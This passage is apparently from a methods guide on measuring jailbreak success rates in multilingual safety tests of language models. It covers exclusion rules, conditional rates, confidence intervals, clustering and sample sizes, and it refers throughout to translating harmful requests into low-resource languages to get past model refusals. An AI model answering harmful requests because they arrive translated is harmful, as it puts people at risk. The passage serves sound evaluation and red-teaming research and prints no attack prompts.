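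The best remedy is to have a speaker of each language read that language's ambiguous responses, or a random sample of them. If half of the ambiguous responses in *IndicSafe* proved unsafe, the overall rate would be 24.9%. This review only fills in missing verdicts, and the clear verdicts may still be wrong.

Limits on response length can also make verdicts unclear. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri allowed 200 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Many models split Indic scripts into smaller fragments than English, so the same limit can cut off an answer before it reaches the harmful part. Dropping truncated answers makes models that comply at length look safer, and counting them as failed attacks does the same for languages that need more tokens. A higher limit avoids most of the problem.

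### Faults in the requests

Whether a badly translated request belongs in the denominator depends on whom the test is meant to represent. An attacker who relies on machine translation will send garbled prompts, so the ones that fail should be counted. If the test measures how a system responds to Swahili speakers, a sentence that no speaker would write should be left out.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much harder each prompt was for models in a given language than in English, and found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. But native speakers traced some of the most extreme cases to severe mistranslations. Removing the mistranslated prompts may barely change a language's overall rate, though it could considerably change a list of the most dangerous requests.

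Reviewers often check only part of a translated list. For *IndicSafe*, bilingual annotators reviewed 50 to 100 of the 500 prompts in each language and flagged or replaced the faulty ones. If a tester removes a faulty Swahili translation, they should also drop the English version from any comparison between the two languages, so that both sets contain the same requests.

Duplicates give one request extra weight. System A complied with five of the 15 Swahili fraud requests, or 33%. If three of those five were almost the same request, removing two would leave three successes in 13, or 23%. Keeping all three is right if the list is meant to reflect use and people send that request three times as often as the others. If the list is meant to cover different kinds of fraud, the duplicates should be removed. Translation can also create duplicates, when two distinct English requests become identical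 in another language.

Harmless requests inflate the success rate because a system should answer them. If 30% of the requests on a list are harmless, and a model answers all of those and 10% of the harmful ones, the observed rate is 37%, almost four times the true rate of 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the 160 requests that Chu and others had used. The requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, when sent once and unchanged. In some categories, including adult content, they succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. One adult-content request asked about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering it would not break any reasonable reading of the providers' policies.

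The denominator can depend heavily on the reviewer. Of the ten political requests on the same list, two broke no rule and seven were borderline. Removing only the first two leaves a denominator of eight, but a strict reviewer who also removes the borderline requests has a denominator of one. It is better to keep borderline requests in a separate group with its own rate. Reviewers should also classify the requests before seeing any responses, or they may take a harmless answer as evidence that the request was harmless too.

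Some prompt lists include harmless requests to test whether a system refuses too much. In *IndicSafe*, 125 of the 500 prompts in each language are harmless controls. If none of them drew an unsafe response, counting only the other 375 would raise the unsafe response rate from 18.7% to 24.9%. Refusals of harmless requests need their own denominator. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports refusals of safe and unsafe prompts separately. One of its two models refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in other languages. Its refusals of unsafe prompts stayed fairly stable, a difference that a combined safety score would have hidden.

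A harmful request can also be a poor test of safety if the model isn't capable of carrying it out. *A Translational Note* ran 100 requests in six languages on a small Llama model and gives its main results for 75 of them. None of the 75 English responses were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 responses (9.3%) in the other five languages. If the remaining 25 requests had been included and produced no unsafe responses, the English rate would have stayed at 0% and the rate for the other languages would have fallen to 7%. The model still looks safer in English because the same requests were left out in every language.

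### Requests the system refused in English

Researchers who study translation as an attack sometimes count only the requests that a system refused in English. The resulting *conditional rate* measures how often translation gets past a refusal. But each system then has its own denominator, which can reverse the ranking of the systems.

Suppose testers send the same 100 requests to models P and Q in English and Swahili. In Swahili, P complies with 40 requests and Q with 60. But Q looks safer if the denominator includes only the requests each model refused in English. P refuses 80 in English and complies with 24 of those in Swahili, a conditional rate of 30%, while Q refuses 40 and complies with 10 of those, or 25%.

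The following breakdown is one possible explanation.

| Result in English | Requests | P complies in Swahili | Q complies in Swahili |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both models refuse | 40 | 6 (15%) | 10 (25%) |
| Only P refuses | 40 | 18 (45%) | 32 (80%) |
| Neither refuses | 20 | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) |
| **All requests** | **100** | **40 (40%)** | **60 (60%)** |

P does better in Swahili in every row. Its conditional rate is worse because its denominator includes the 40 harder requests in the second row. Q failed those in English, so its denominator contains only the requests that were easiest for both models to refuse.

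The testers could restrict the comparison to the 40 requests that both models refused, where P again does better, by 15% to 25%. Both models then have the same denominator, but it changes whenever the testers add another model, and it excludes every request that any model failed in English. *Disentangling Language Effects* similarly notes that analysing only the cases that occur under both of its conditions makes the groups more alike, but selects them by something that happened after the treatment, which can introduce its own bias.

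English refusals are also partly a matter of chance. A model that refuses every request with a probability of 80%, independently each time and in any language, would refuse about 80 of 100 requests in English and then comply with about 16 of those 80 in Swahili. Resending the 80 requests in English would work just as often, so the conditional rate of 20% is not evidence that translation had an effect. Testers who report a conditional rate should therefore repeat the refused requests in English as a control.

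Measuring the change in refusals from English to another language can mislead in a similar way. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B went from 100 refusals in English to seven in Somali, and Aya-23-8B went from 83 to five. Aya's refusal rate fell less, by 78 percentage points compared with Llama's 93, because Aya refused fewer prompts in English, but it also refused slightly fewer in Somali.

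The same effect appears on a much larger scale in Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which covers ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The company, which sells multilingual evaluation, grouped the models by how much their rate of unsafe responses rose outside English. The rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the most affected group. It rose by less than six points in the least affected group, but those models were unsafe in every language. Ranking the ten models from smallest increase to largest would put them first.

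Welo Data concludes that translation often gets past an English refusal. That claim is about a conditional rate, the share of requests refused in English that the model answers when they are translated. The increases Welo Data publishes compare overall rates, so they don't show how often this happens. The test material also mixed safe and controversial prompts with harmful ones. A report of conditional rates from such a test should include the number of harmful requests each model refused in English and the rate over all harmful requests in each language.

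### Fixing the rules and counting the losses

Keeping or dropping each of seven kinds of problem trial gives 128 possible sets of exclusion rules. A tester who chooses among them after seeing the results can easily pick one that favours a preferred system, even unintentionally. Testers should therefore write down their exclusion rules before sending the first request.

Reviewers can remove duplicates, bad translations and harmless requests for every system at once, before any system has answered. Problems with responses differ from system to system, so testers should by default keep those trials in the denominator and publish bounds for any missing verdicts. Testers also need rules for how often to resend after an error, whether a filter block counts as a refusal, and who rereads unclear verdicts. If an unforeseen problem forces a rule change after the test, they should report the rate under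 both rules.

A flow count shows how many trials dropped out at each stage, for each language and system. Suppose the example test began with 518 requests, and reviewers removed 18 before sending the other 500.

| | A: English | A: Hindi | A: Swahili | B: English | B: Hindi | B: Swahili |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planned requests | 410 | 84 | 24 | 410 | 84 | 24 |
| Removed: duplicate | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
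| Removed: not harmful | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Removed: faulty wording | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Sent** | **400** | **80** | **20** | **400** | **80** | **20** |
| No response after retries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unintelligible | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refused | 372 | 63 | 9 | 350 | 67 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 28 | 15 | 7 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| **Rate over all sent** | **7.0%** | **18.8%** | **35.0%** | **12.0%** | **15.0%** | **15.0%** |
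| Rate over clear verdicts | 7.0% | 19.2% | 43.8% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| Upper bound | 7.0% | 21.3% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 15.0% |

The rate over all sent requests is also the lower bound. The treatment of missing and unintelligible responses changes the rate by more than three points only in A's Swahili column, and it doesn't change which system has the higher rate in any of the three languages.

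## Putting an interval around a single rate

System B complied with three of the 20 Swahili requests, or 15%. If its true rate on requests of this kind were 10%, about a third of such tests would produce three or more successes. If it were 30%, about one test in nine would produce three or fewer. So 3/20 fits both rates. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, and methods for computing one differ in how they define a reasonable fit.

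The formulas below assume that the testers drew *n* requests independently from the population they want to describe and sent each one once. The requests may differ in difficulty. If *p* is the true success rate in that population, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly *s* successes is C(*n*, *s*) *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*).

### Four ways to compute the interval

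The textbook method is the normal approximation, or *Wald interval*. With *p̂* = *s*/*n* as the observed rate, it is

*p̂* ± *z* √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* ], where *z* = 1.96 for 95%.

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how far the observed rate typically lies from the true one. For 3/20 it is 8.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.6% to 30.6%. This interval is easy to compute, but its lower limit is impossible because a success rate can't be negative. The formula is flawed because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, while the scatter of results depends on the true rate.

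The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It contains every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed at *p* itself. Its limits are the two solutions of (*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which are

{ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ] } / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3/20 this gives 5.2% to 36.0%. At a true rate of 36.0%, the standard error is 10.7 points, and the observed 15% is exactly 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. The interval is asymmetric around the observed rate because its midpoint, 20.6%, is a weighted average of 15% and 50%, and the weight on 50% shrinks as *n* grows. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, offer a shortcut, which is to add two successes and two failures and then use the Wald formula. This changes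 3/20 to 5/24 and gives an interval of 4.6% to 37.1%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* works from the binomial distribution directly, which is why many textbooks call it exact. Its lower limit is the true rate at which *s* or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which *s* or fewer would. Software finds them as points of a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

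lower = *B*(0.025; *s*, *n* − *s* + 1), upper = *B*(0.975; *s* + 1, *n* − *s*),

where *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies. For 3/20 the limits are 3.2% and 37.9%. Whatever the true rate, this interval contains it in at least 95% of repeated tests. None of the other three methods guarantees that.

A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible true rate was before the test. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and *s* successes in *n* trials give the distribution Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. With the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible, 3 successes in 20 trials give Beta(4, 18) and an interval from 5.4% to 36.3%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives 4.4% to 34.9%.

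Unlike a confidence interval, the Bayesian method gives a probability that the true rate lies in a given range. Under the uniform prior, there is a 63% probability that B's true Swahili rate is below 20%. But the interval can depend heavily on the prior. A tester who chose Beta(20, 100) based on earlier tests would report 10.8% to 23.0% for the same 3/20. That interval is less than half as wide as the one under the uniform prior, and the extra precision comes from the earlier tests, which may have covered other languages or an older model. Anyone who publishes a Bayesian interval should state the prior and also give the result under a uniform one.

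| Result | Rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, Swahili weapons: 2/5 | 40.0% | −2.9% to 82.9% | 11.8% to 76.9% | 5.3% to 85.3% | 11.8% to 77.7% |
| B, Swahili: 3/20 | 15.0% | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.2% to 37.9% | 5.4% to 36.3% |
| A, Swahili: 7/20 | 35.0% | 14.1% to 55.9% | 18.1% to 56.7% | 15.4% to 59.2% | 18.1% to 57.0% |
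| A, English: 28/400 | 7.0% | 4.5% to 9.5% | 4.9% to 9.9% | 4.7% to 10.0% | 4.9% to 9.9% |

The choice of method moves the interval's limits by at most half a percentage point with 400 requests and by up to 15 points with five. No method gives a precise estimate from five requests, since A's true rate for Swahili weapons requests could be anything from about one in eight to three in four.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

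An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. Agresti and Coull calculated coverage for 95% intervals at true rates between 0% and 100%, then averaged the results, weighting every true rate equally.

| Trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
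| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the *t* distribution, a common remedy for small samples, raises the Wald figure for five trials to only 66.4%.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations, with 200 datasets for each combination of 100 randomly drawn true rates and four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval in large samples. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, close to what Agresti and Coull had calculated. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell well short of 95% in small samples. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

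The Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. They therefore repeated the simulation with true rates drawn from other distributions, including one centred on about 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, which is a cautious error, and the error shrank as the number of questions grew.

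Average coverage over all possible rates also overstates how well the Wald interval works for attack success rates, because most of them are low and the interval does worst at low rates. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the tester sends 20 requests. In 36% of such tests, no request succeeds and the Wald interval is a single point at zero. Across all such tests, the Wald interval contains the true rate 64% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson.

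A large sample doesn't reliably fix the Wald interval either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its coverage rises and falls erratically as *n* changes. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% with 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because the interval for exactly one success has an upper limit just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so it no longer contains the true rate. Many textbooks permit the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower under that rule, however large the sample.

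Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and the simpler Agresti-Coull interval above that, and they call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". Kaur asks red teams to report Clopper-Pearson limits for every harm category. The two recommendations suit different claims. Wilson is the better default for a table of rates, since its intervals are narrower and contain the true rate about as often as their confidence level states. If a developer claims that a harm rate is at most some figure, readers need a guarantee that the procedure errs no more often than stated, and Clopper-Pearson provides one. For 3 successes in 20 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about four percentage points wider than Wilson's.

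The Wilson interval misses the true rate too often when that rate is close to zero. With 100 trials, its coverage falls to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.2%. A single success in 100 gives a lower limit of 0.18%, so if the true rate is just below that, every test with at least one success produces an interval that lies entirely above it. These misses overstate the danger, which matters less in a safety report than understating it. Brown and colleagues correct them by setting the lower limit after one success to 0.051/*n*, or 0.05% for 1/100.

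### When nothing succeeds

If all 20 Swahili attacks on system B had failed, its observed rate would be 0% and its Wald interval would be 0% to 0%, which would imply complete certainty after 20 trials. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals like this on a real 20-question benchmark, where some models got every answer right or every answer wrong.

The correct bound takes only a few steps. If the true rate is *p*, all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

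(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail, so 0.05 becomes 0.025 and 3/*n* becomes 3.69/*n*.

| Requests, none successful | Rule of three | Exact, one-sided | Exact, two-sided |
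|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 60% | 45.1% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

The rule of three always errs upwards, and from about 50 requests the error is too small to matter.

Testers should choose between the one-sided and the two-sided bound before seeing the results. The one-sided bound suits a test whose only purpose is to show that a rate is low. In a table where the other cells have two-sided intervals, 0/20 should have one too, with an upper limit of 16.8%. If a tester uses two-sided intervals when there are successes but switches to the one-sided bound when there are none (13.9% for 0/20), the intervals will miss the true rate in more than 5% of tests for some true rates.

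Other methods need care when no attempts succeed. For 0/20, Wilson gives an upper limit of 16.1%, which is close enough to the exact limit of 16.8%. The Jeffreys upper limit is only 11.7%, and Brown and colleagues replace it with the exact limit because the original interval contains the true rate too rarely when that rate is small. With a uniform prior, the two-sided Bayesian interval has a lower limit of 0.1%, so it excludes zero even though the data are consistent with a rate of zero. A one-sided Bayesian upper bound, here 13.3%, avoids this problem.

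A zero in a small cell is also common for systems that are not especially safe. System B complied with 12% of the English requests. If its true rate in Swahili were also 12%, 20 Swahili requests would produce no successes 8% of the time, and the five weapons requests would produce none 53% of the time.

### How much a clean run proves

Readers can use an upper bound to see which rates the result makes implausible, but not how far the result should change their minds about a particular claim, such as a developer's claim to have halved the harm rate. Kaur calculates that change for a test with no successes in 520 requests, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench.

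A clean run of 520 hardly distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The probability of a clean run is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Somebody who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

The same run is strong evidence at higher rates. Between 1% and 0.5% the likelihood ratio is 0.07, which moves the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. To bring the ratio down to a chosen value *τ*, the tester needs roughly

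*n* = −ln *τ* / [ *p*(1 − *r*) ]

clean trials, where *p* is the higher rate and *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 requests for 1% against 0.5%, and 4,602 for 0.1% against 0.05%. Kaur derives *τ* from the costs of being wrong. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, *τ* is 0.01. That requires 915 clean trials at the higher pair of rates and 9,204 at the lower.

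Setting an upper bound takes fewer trials. At a true rate of 1%, a run of 299 requests is clean slightly less than 5% of the time, so 299 clean trials are enough to set a one-sided 95% bound of 1% on the harm rate. This is consistent with the weak result for 520 requests, because a clean run of 520 puts the bound at 0.57%, above both 0.1% and 0.05%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 29,956.

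Testing for very rare harms takes an impractical number of requests. Even 100,000 clean requests cannot double the odds favoring half a given rate over the full rate if the full rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other evidence or on stronger attacks. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then favor the system being safe as strongly as about 4,400 clean requests favor a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and estimating the first would require running the campaign against systems already known to be unsafe, which few developers report doing.

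All these figures assume independent trials, but lists of harmful requests often break that assumption because many of the requests share a template. Suppose 300 requests come from 30 templates with ten variants each. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the tester has run only 30 independent trials, and a run with no successful jailbreaks gives an upper bound of 9.5% instead of 1%.

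Weaker dependence also matters. If the true rate is 1%, the correlation between results from the same template is 0.1, and the templates' own success rates follow a beta distribution, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 300 requests is 12%, not 5%. The tester then needs about 430 requests from 43 templates for the 1% bound, so 299 is a minimum. Kaur acknowledges the problem and adds that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not a hundred.

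### How many requests a cell needs

Each cell needs enough requests of its own. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a task with a handful of questions shouldn't be treated as a large sample just because it belongs to a large benchmark. In the invented test, the Swahili weapons cell is still a sample of five, even though the whole test has 500 requests.

The table gives the Wilson interval for an observed rate of 20%, and the width for 40% as well.

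| Requests | Interval at 20% | Width at 20% | Width at 40% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3.6% to 62.4% | 58.8 points | 65.2 points |
| 20 | 8.1% to 41.6% | 33.5 points | 39.5 points |
| 50 | 11.2% to 33.0% | 21.8 points | 26.2 points |
| 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 15.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 400 | 16.4% to 24.2% | 7.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 17.6% to 22.6% | 5.0 points | 6.1 points |

Halving the width takes about four times as many requests. For planning, the Wald formula is good enough. A margin of ±*d* around an expected rate *p* needs about

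*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

requests. At a rate of 35%, like system A's in Swahili, a margin of ±10 points takes 88 requests, more than four times the number in the example. A tester with no idea what rate to expect can put in 50%, the worst case, and send 97.

A margin of ±5 points at a rate of 20% takes 246 requests, or 1,476 for all six cells. If the testers can run only 500, spreading them evenly would put about 83 in each cell and give a margin of roughly ±9 points. The English fraud rate would become less precise, but the Swahili weapons rate would become precise enough to report. A five-point margin is useless at low rates, and a margin of ±0.5 points around a rate of 1% takes about 1,500 requests. If that is too many, the testers can plan for an upper bound instead.

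These sizes are for describing one rate. Showing that two rates differ needs an interval for the difference, which is a separate calculation.

### Errors outside the interval

None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of refusals as successes, and a system refuses all 400 requests. The judge will report about 20 successes, giving a Wilson interval of 3.3% to 7.6%, which excludes the true rate of zero. A judge that misses successes makes the rate look too low. If it detects only half of them, 299 trials with no reported successes put the upper bound on the true rate at about 2% rather than 1%.

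The interval also doesn't apply to requests unlike those on the list. Kaur compared two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test sets differ from real attacks. But if a system fails mostly on requests that the list leaves out, it could pass every trial in a test of any length and still have a high harm rate in use.

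The interval around a success rate doesn't account for attacks that nobody tried, and those can matter most. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, the Wilson interval for the share of randomly assembled jailbreaks that proved universal runs from 5.0% to 8.0%, but 77% of the experts' jailbreaks were universal.

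## Handling repeated samples and translated prompts

The interval formulas so far assume that each trial uses a new request drawn at random from the population. Suppose a tester has 50 harmful requests, sends each one ten times, and records 100 successes in 500 responses, or 20%. If the responses were independent, the margin of error would be ±3.5 percentage points. But some requests succeed nearly every time and others never do, so the result of the first attempt often predicts the other nine. Responses to 500 different requests would be far better evidence about requests in general.

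Results that tend to agree because they share a request, a template or a source form a *cluster*. The *within-cluster correlation*, ρ, is 0 if results from the same cluster agree no more often than results from different clusters, and 1 if they always agree. For repeated attempts at the same request,

ρ = Var(*p*ᵢ) / [ *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ],

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that one attempt at request *i* succeeds, *p̄* is the average of these chances, and Var(*p*ᵢ) is their variance. At a 20% success rate, ρ = 0.6 means that after one success, another attempt at the same request succeeds 68% of the time. After a failure, it succeeds only 8% of the time.

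### The design effect

Suppose each cluster has *m* results (*m* now counts results per cluster, not requests), and each result has variance σ². The sum of independent results would have variance *m*σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The factor by which it grows is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

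With ten attempts per request and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 6.4. The 500 responses are equivalent to about 78 independent ones (500/6.4), and the margin grows by a factor of √6.4, from ±3.5 to ±8.9 points. The table shows other ways to divide the same 500 responses, again with ρ = 0.6 and a 20% rate.

| Requests | Attempts at each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
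| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 250 | 2 | 1.6 | 313 | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 | 147 | ±6.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 6.4 | 78 | ±8.9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 30.4 | 16 | ±19.3 points |

Extra attempts at the same 50 requests do little to narrow the margin of error. One attempt at each request gives ±11.1 points, ten give ±8.9, and an unlimited number would still give ±8.6. Repetition averages out random variation between attempts at the same request, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which requests are on the list.

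### Clustered standard errors

A tester doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because the results themselves show how strongly they agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method for this from the social sciences to the evaluation of language models. If *s* is the score of one result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), *s̄* is the overall rate and *n* is the total number of results, the clustered standard error is

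√{ SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) },

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results within the same cluster. Two results on the same side of the average add to the sum, and two on opposite sides reduce it. If the results are independent, the sum is close to zero.

The calculation is easier by hand if the tester first sums each request's deviations from the average. In the example, a request that never succeeds has ten deviations of −0.2, which sum to −2.

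| Successes in ten attempts | Requests | Sum of deviations | Its square | Squares for all such requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 | −2 | 4 | 128 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 72 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 64 | 320 |
| **Total** | **50** | | | **520** |

The clustered standard error is √520/500, or 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 20% ± 8.9 points. The ordinary standard error is 1.8 points. The design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Here it is 6.5, which implies that ρ is about 0.6.

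Like the Wald interval, this interval is symmetric and performs poorly at low rates. A simple remedy is to use the equivalent number of independent trials in the Wilson formula. With a rate of 20% and *n* = 500/6.5 ≈ 77, that gives 12.6% to 30.3%. If no attempt succeeds, the clustered standard error is zero, so the cautious choice is to count each request as one trial and use the bounds for zero successes in 50 trials.

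Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. A reader who sees "500 responses to 50 requests" at least knows that 500 overstates the size of the test.

### Resampling whole requests

A bootstrap that draws whole requests also accounts for clustering. It has five steps:

1. List the 50 requests, each with all ten of its outcomes.
2. Draw 50 requests from the list at random, returning each to the list before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
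3. Compute the success rate over all outcomes of the drawn requests.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting rates and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

In the example, the remaining range is about 12% to 29%. Drawing from the 500 responses individually would be a mistake, because it breaks up the clusters and gives the ±3.5-point margin again.

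Drawing a request and then redrawing its outcomes at random is also a mistake. The recorded outcomes already include the chance variation between attempts, so redrawing them counts that variation twice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, avoids this by keeping all 20 outcomes of every task it draws. Dinu and Zeba likewise resample whole cases, but they warn that the resulting interval, like the Wald interval, shrinks to a point if all cases have the same result.

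### These requests or requests like them

Both methods estimate how far the rate would move with a different set of 50 requests, so they suit claims about requests of this kind in general. If the claim covers only these 50 requests, only the attempts vary, and the margin in the example is ±2.2 points. The ±3.5-point margin that ignores clustering is too wide for a claim about these 50 requests and much too narrow for a claim about requests of this kind.

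In an intermediate case, the tester draws the 50 requests from a collection of 60 and wants the rate for the whole collection. The margin is smaller because only ten requests remain untested. With ρ = 0.6, it is about ±4.1 points. Survey statisticians call this adjustment a finite-population correction. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that it matters for benchmarks, because many have only a few dozen templates or sources to draw from.

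### Translations, templates and testers

Translations of one request also form a cluster, since a request that is harmless or badly worded in English usually has the same fault in Hindi. Miller's example is MGSM, a test with 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. The ordinary standard error for its 2,500 results was 0.86 points, and the clustered standard error was 1.62 points. The design effect was therefore about 3.5, so the 2,500 results were about as precise as 700 independent ones.

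This affects rates pooled over languages. For example, Yong and colleagues made 2,080 attempts in four low-resource languages from 520 requests. The rate for one language doesn't need this correction if each request appears in it once.

Attack templates can create even stronger clusters, because a system that has learned to recognise a template may refuse every request inside it. Results from the same human tester are also correlated, because testers differ in skill and favour different approaches. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. If five testers make 100 attempts each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 500 attempts give about as much information as 84 independent ones.

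Often there are several levels. If a tester sends each request ten times and every request belongs to one template, the attempts sit inside requests and the requests inside templates. Clustering by template then covers both levels. If every request appears in every template, neither contains the other, and the tester needs two-way clustering. The usual formula combines three squared standard errors:

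*V* = *V*(request) + *V*(template) − *V*(both).

The first variance estimate clusters results that share a request, the second clusters those that share a template, and the third clusters only those that share both. Subtracting the third from the sum of the first two avoids counting the same variation twice. With standard errors of 4.6, 5.0 and 1.8 points, the combined standard error is about 6.6 points. A statistical model with separate random effects for requests and templates serves the same purpose.

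### When there are few clusters

Standard errors from the clustered formula or the cluster bootstrap tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Qiu measured this problem with GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many versions of a question from each template. One small model answered the questions, and Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100, varying the number of templates they came from. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals.

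| Templates × questions from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The interval that ignores templates stayed the same width throughout, while the actual spread more than tripled. Resampling templates works well with 50 templates but not with ten. On a set of coding tasks clustered by software repository, coverage fell to 53% with two repositories and to zero with one, because a single repository leaves nothing to resample.

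With only a few clusters, testers should at least replace 1.96 with the multiplier from the *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. If the clusters are five testers, the multiplier is 2.78. There are also small-sample corrections, such as CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap. As Qiu points out, these still rely on the clusters in the sample, and no calculation on results from one tester can show how much testers differ.

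Alternatively, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary margin by √[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. For one-shot scores on concentrated samples, this restored coverage to 93–98% in mathematics and 94–95% in coding.

Earlier results can also help plan a test. A pilot on 15 of the original mathematics questions gave a ρ of 0.74. Qiu used the pilot to predict that ten templates with ten questions each would give 3.49 times the standard deviation of 100 templates with one each. The measured ratio was 3.52. The plain design-effect formula predicted only 2.77, because it has no finite-population correction and the 100-template sample included a large share of the available templates.

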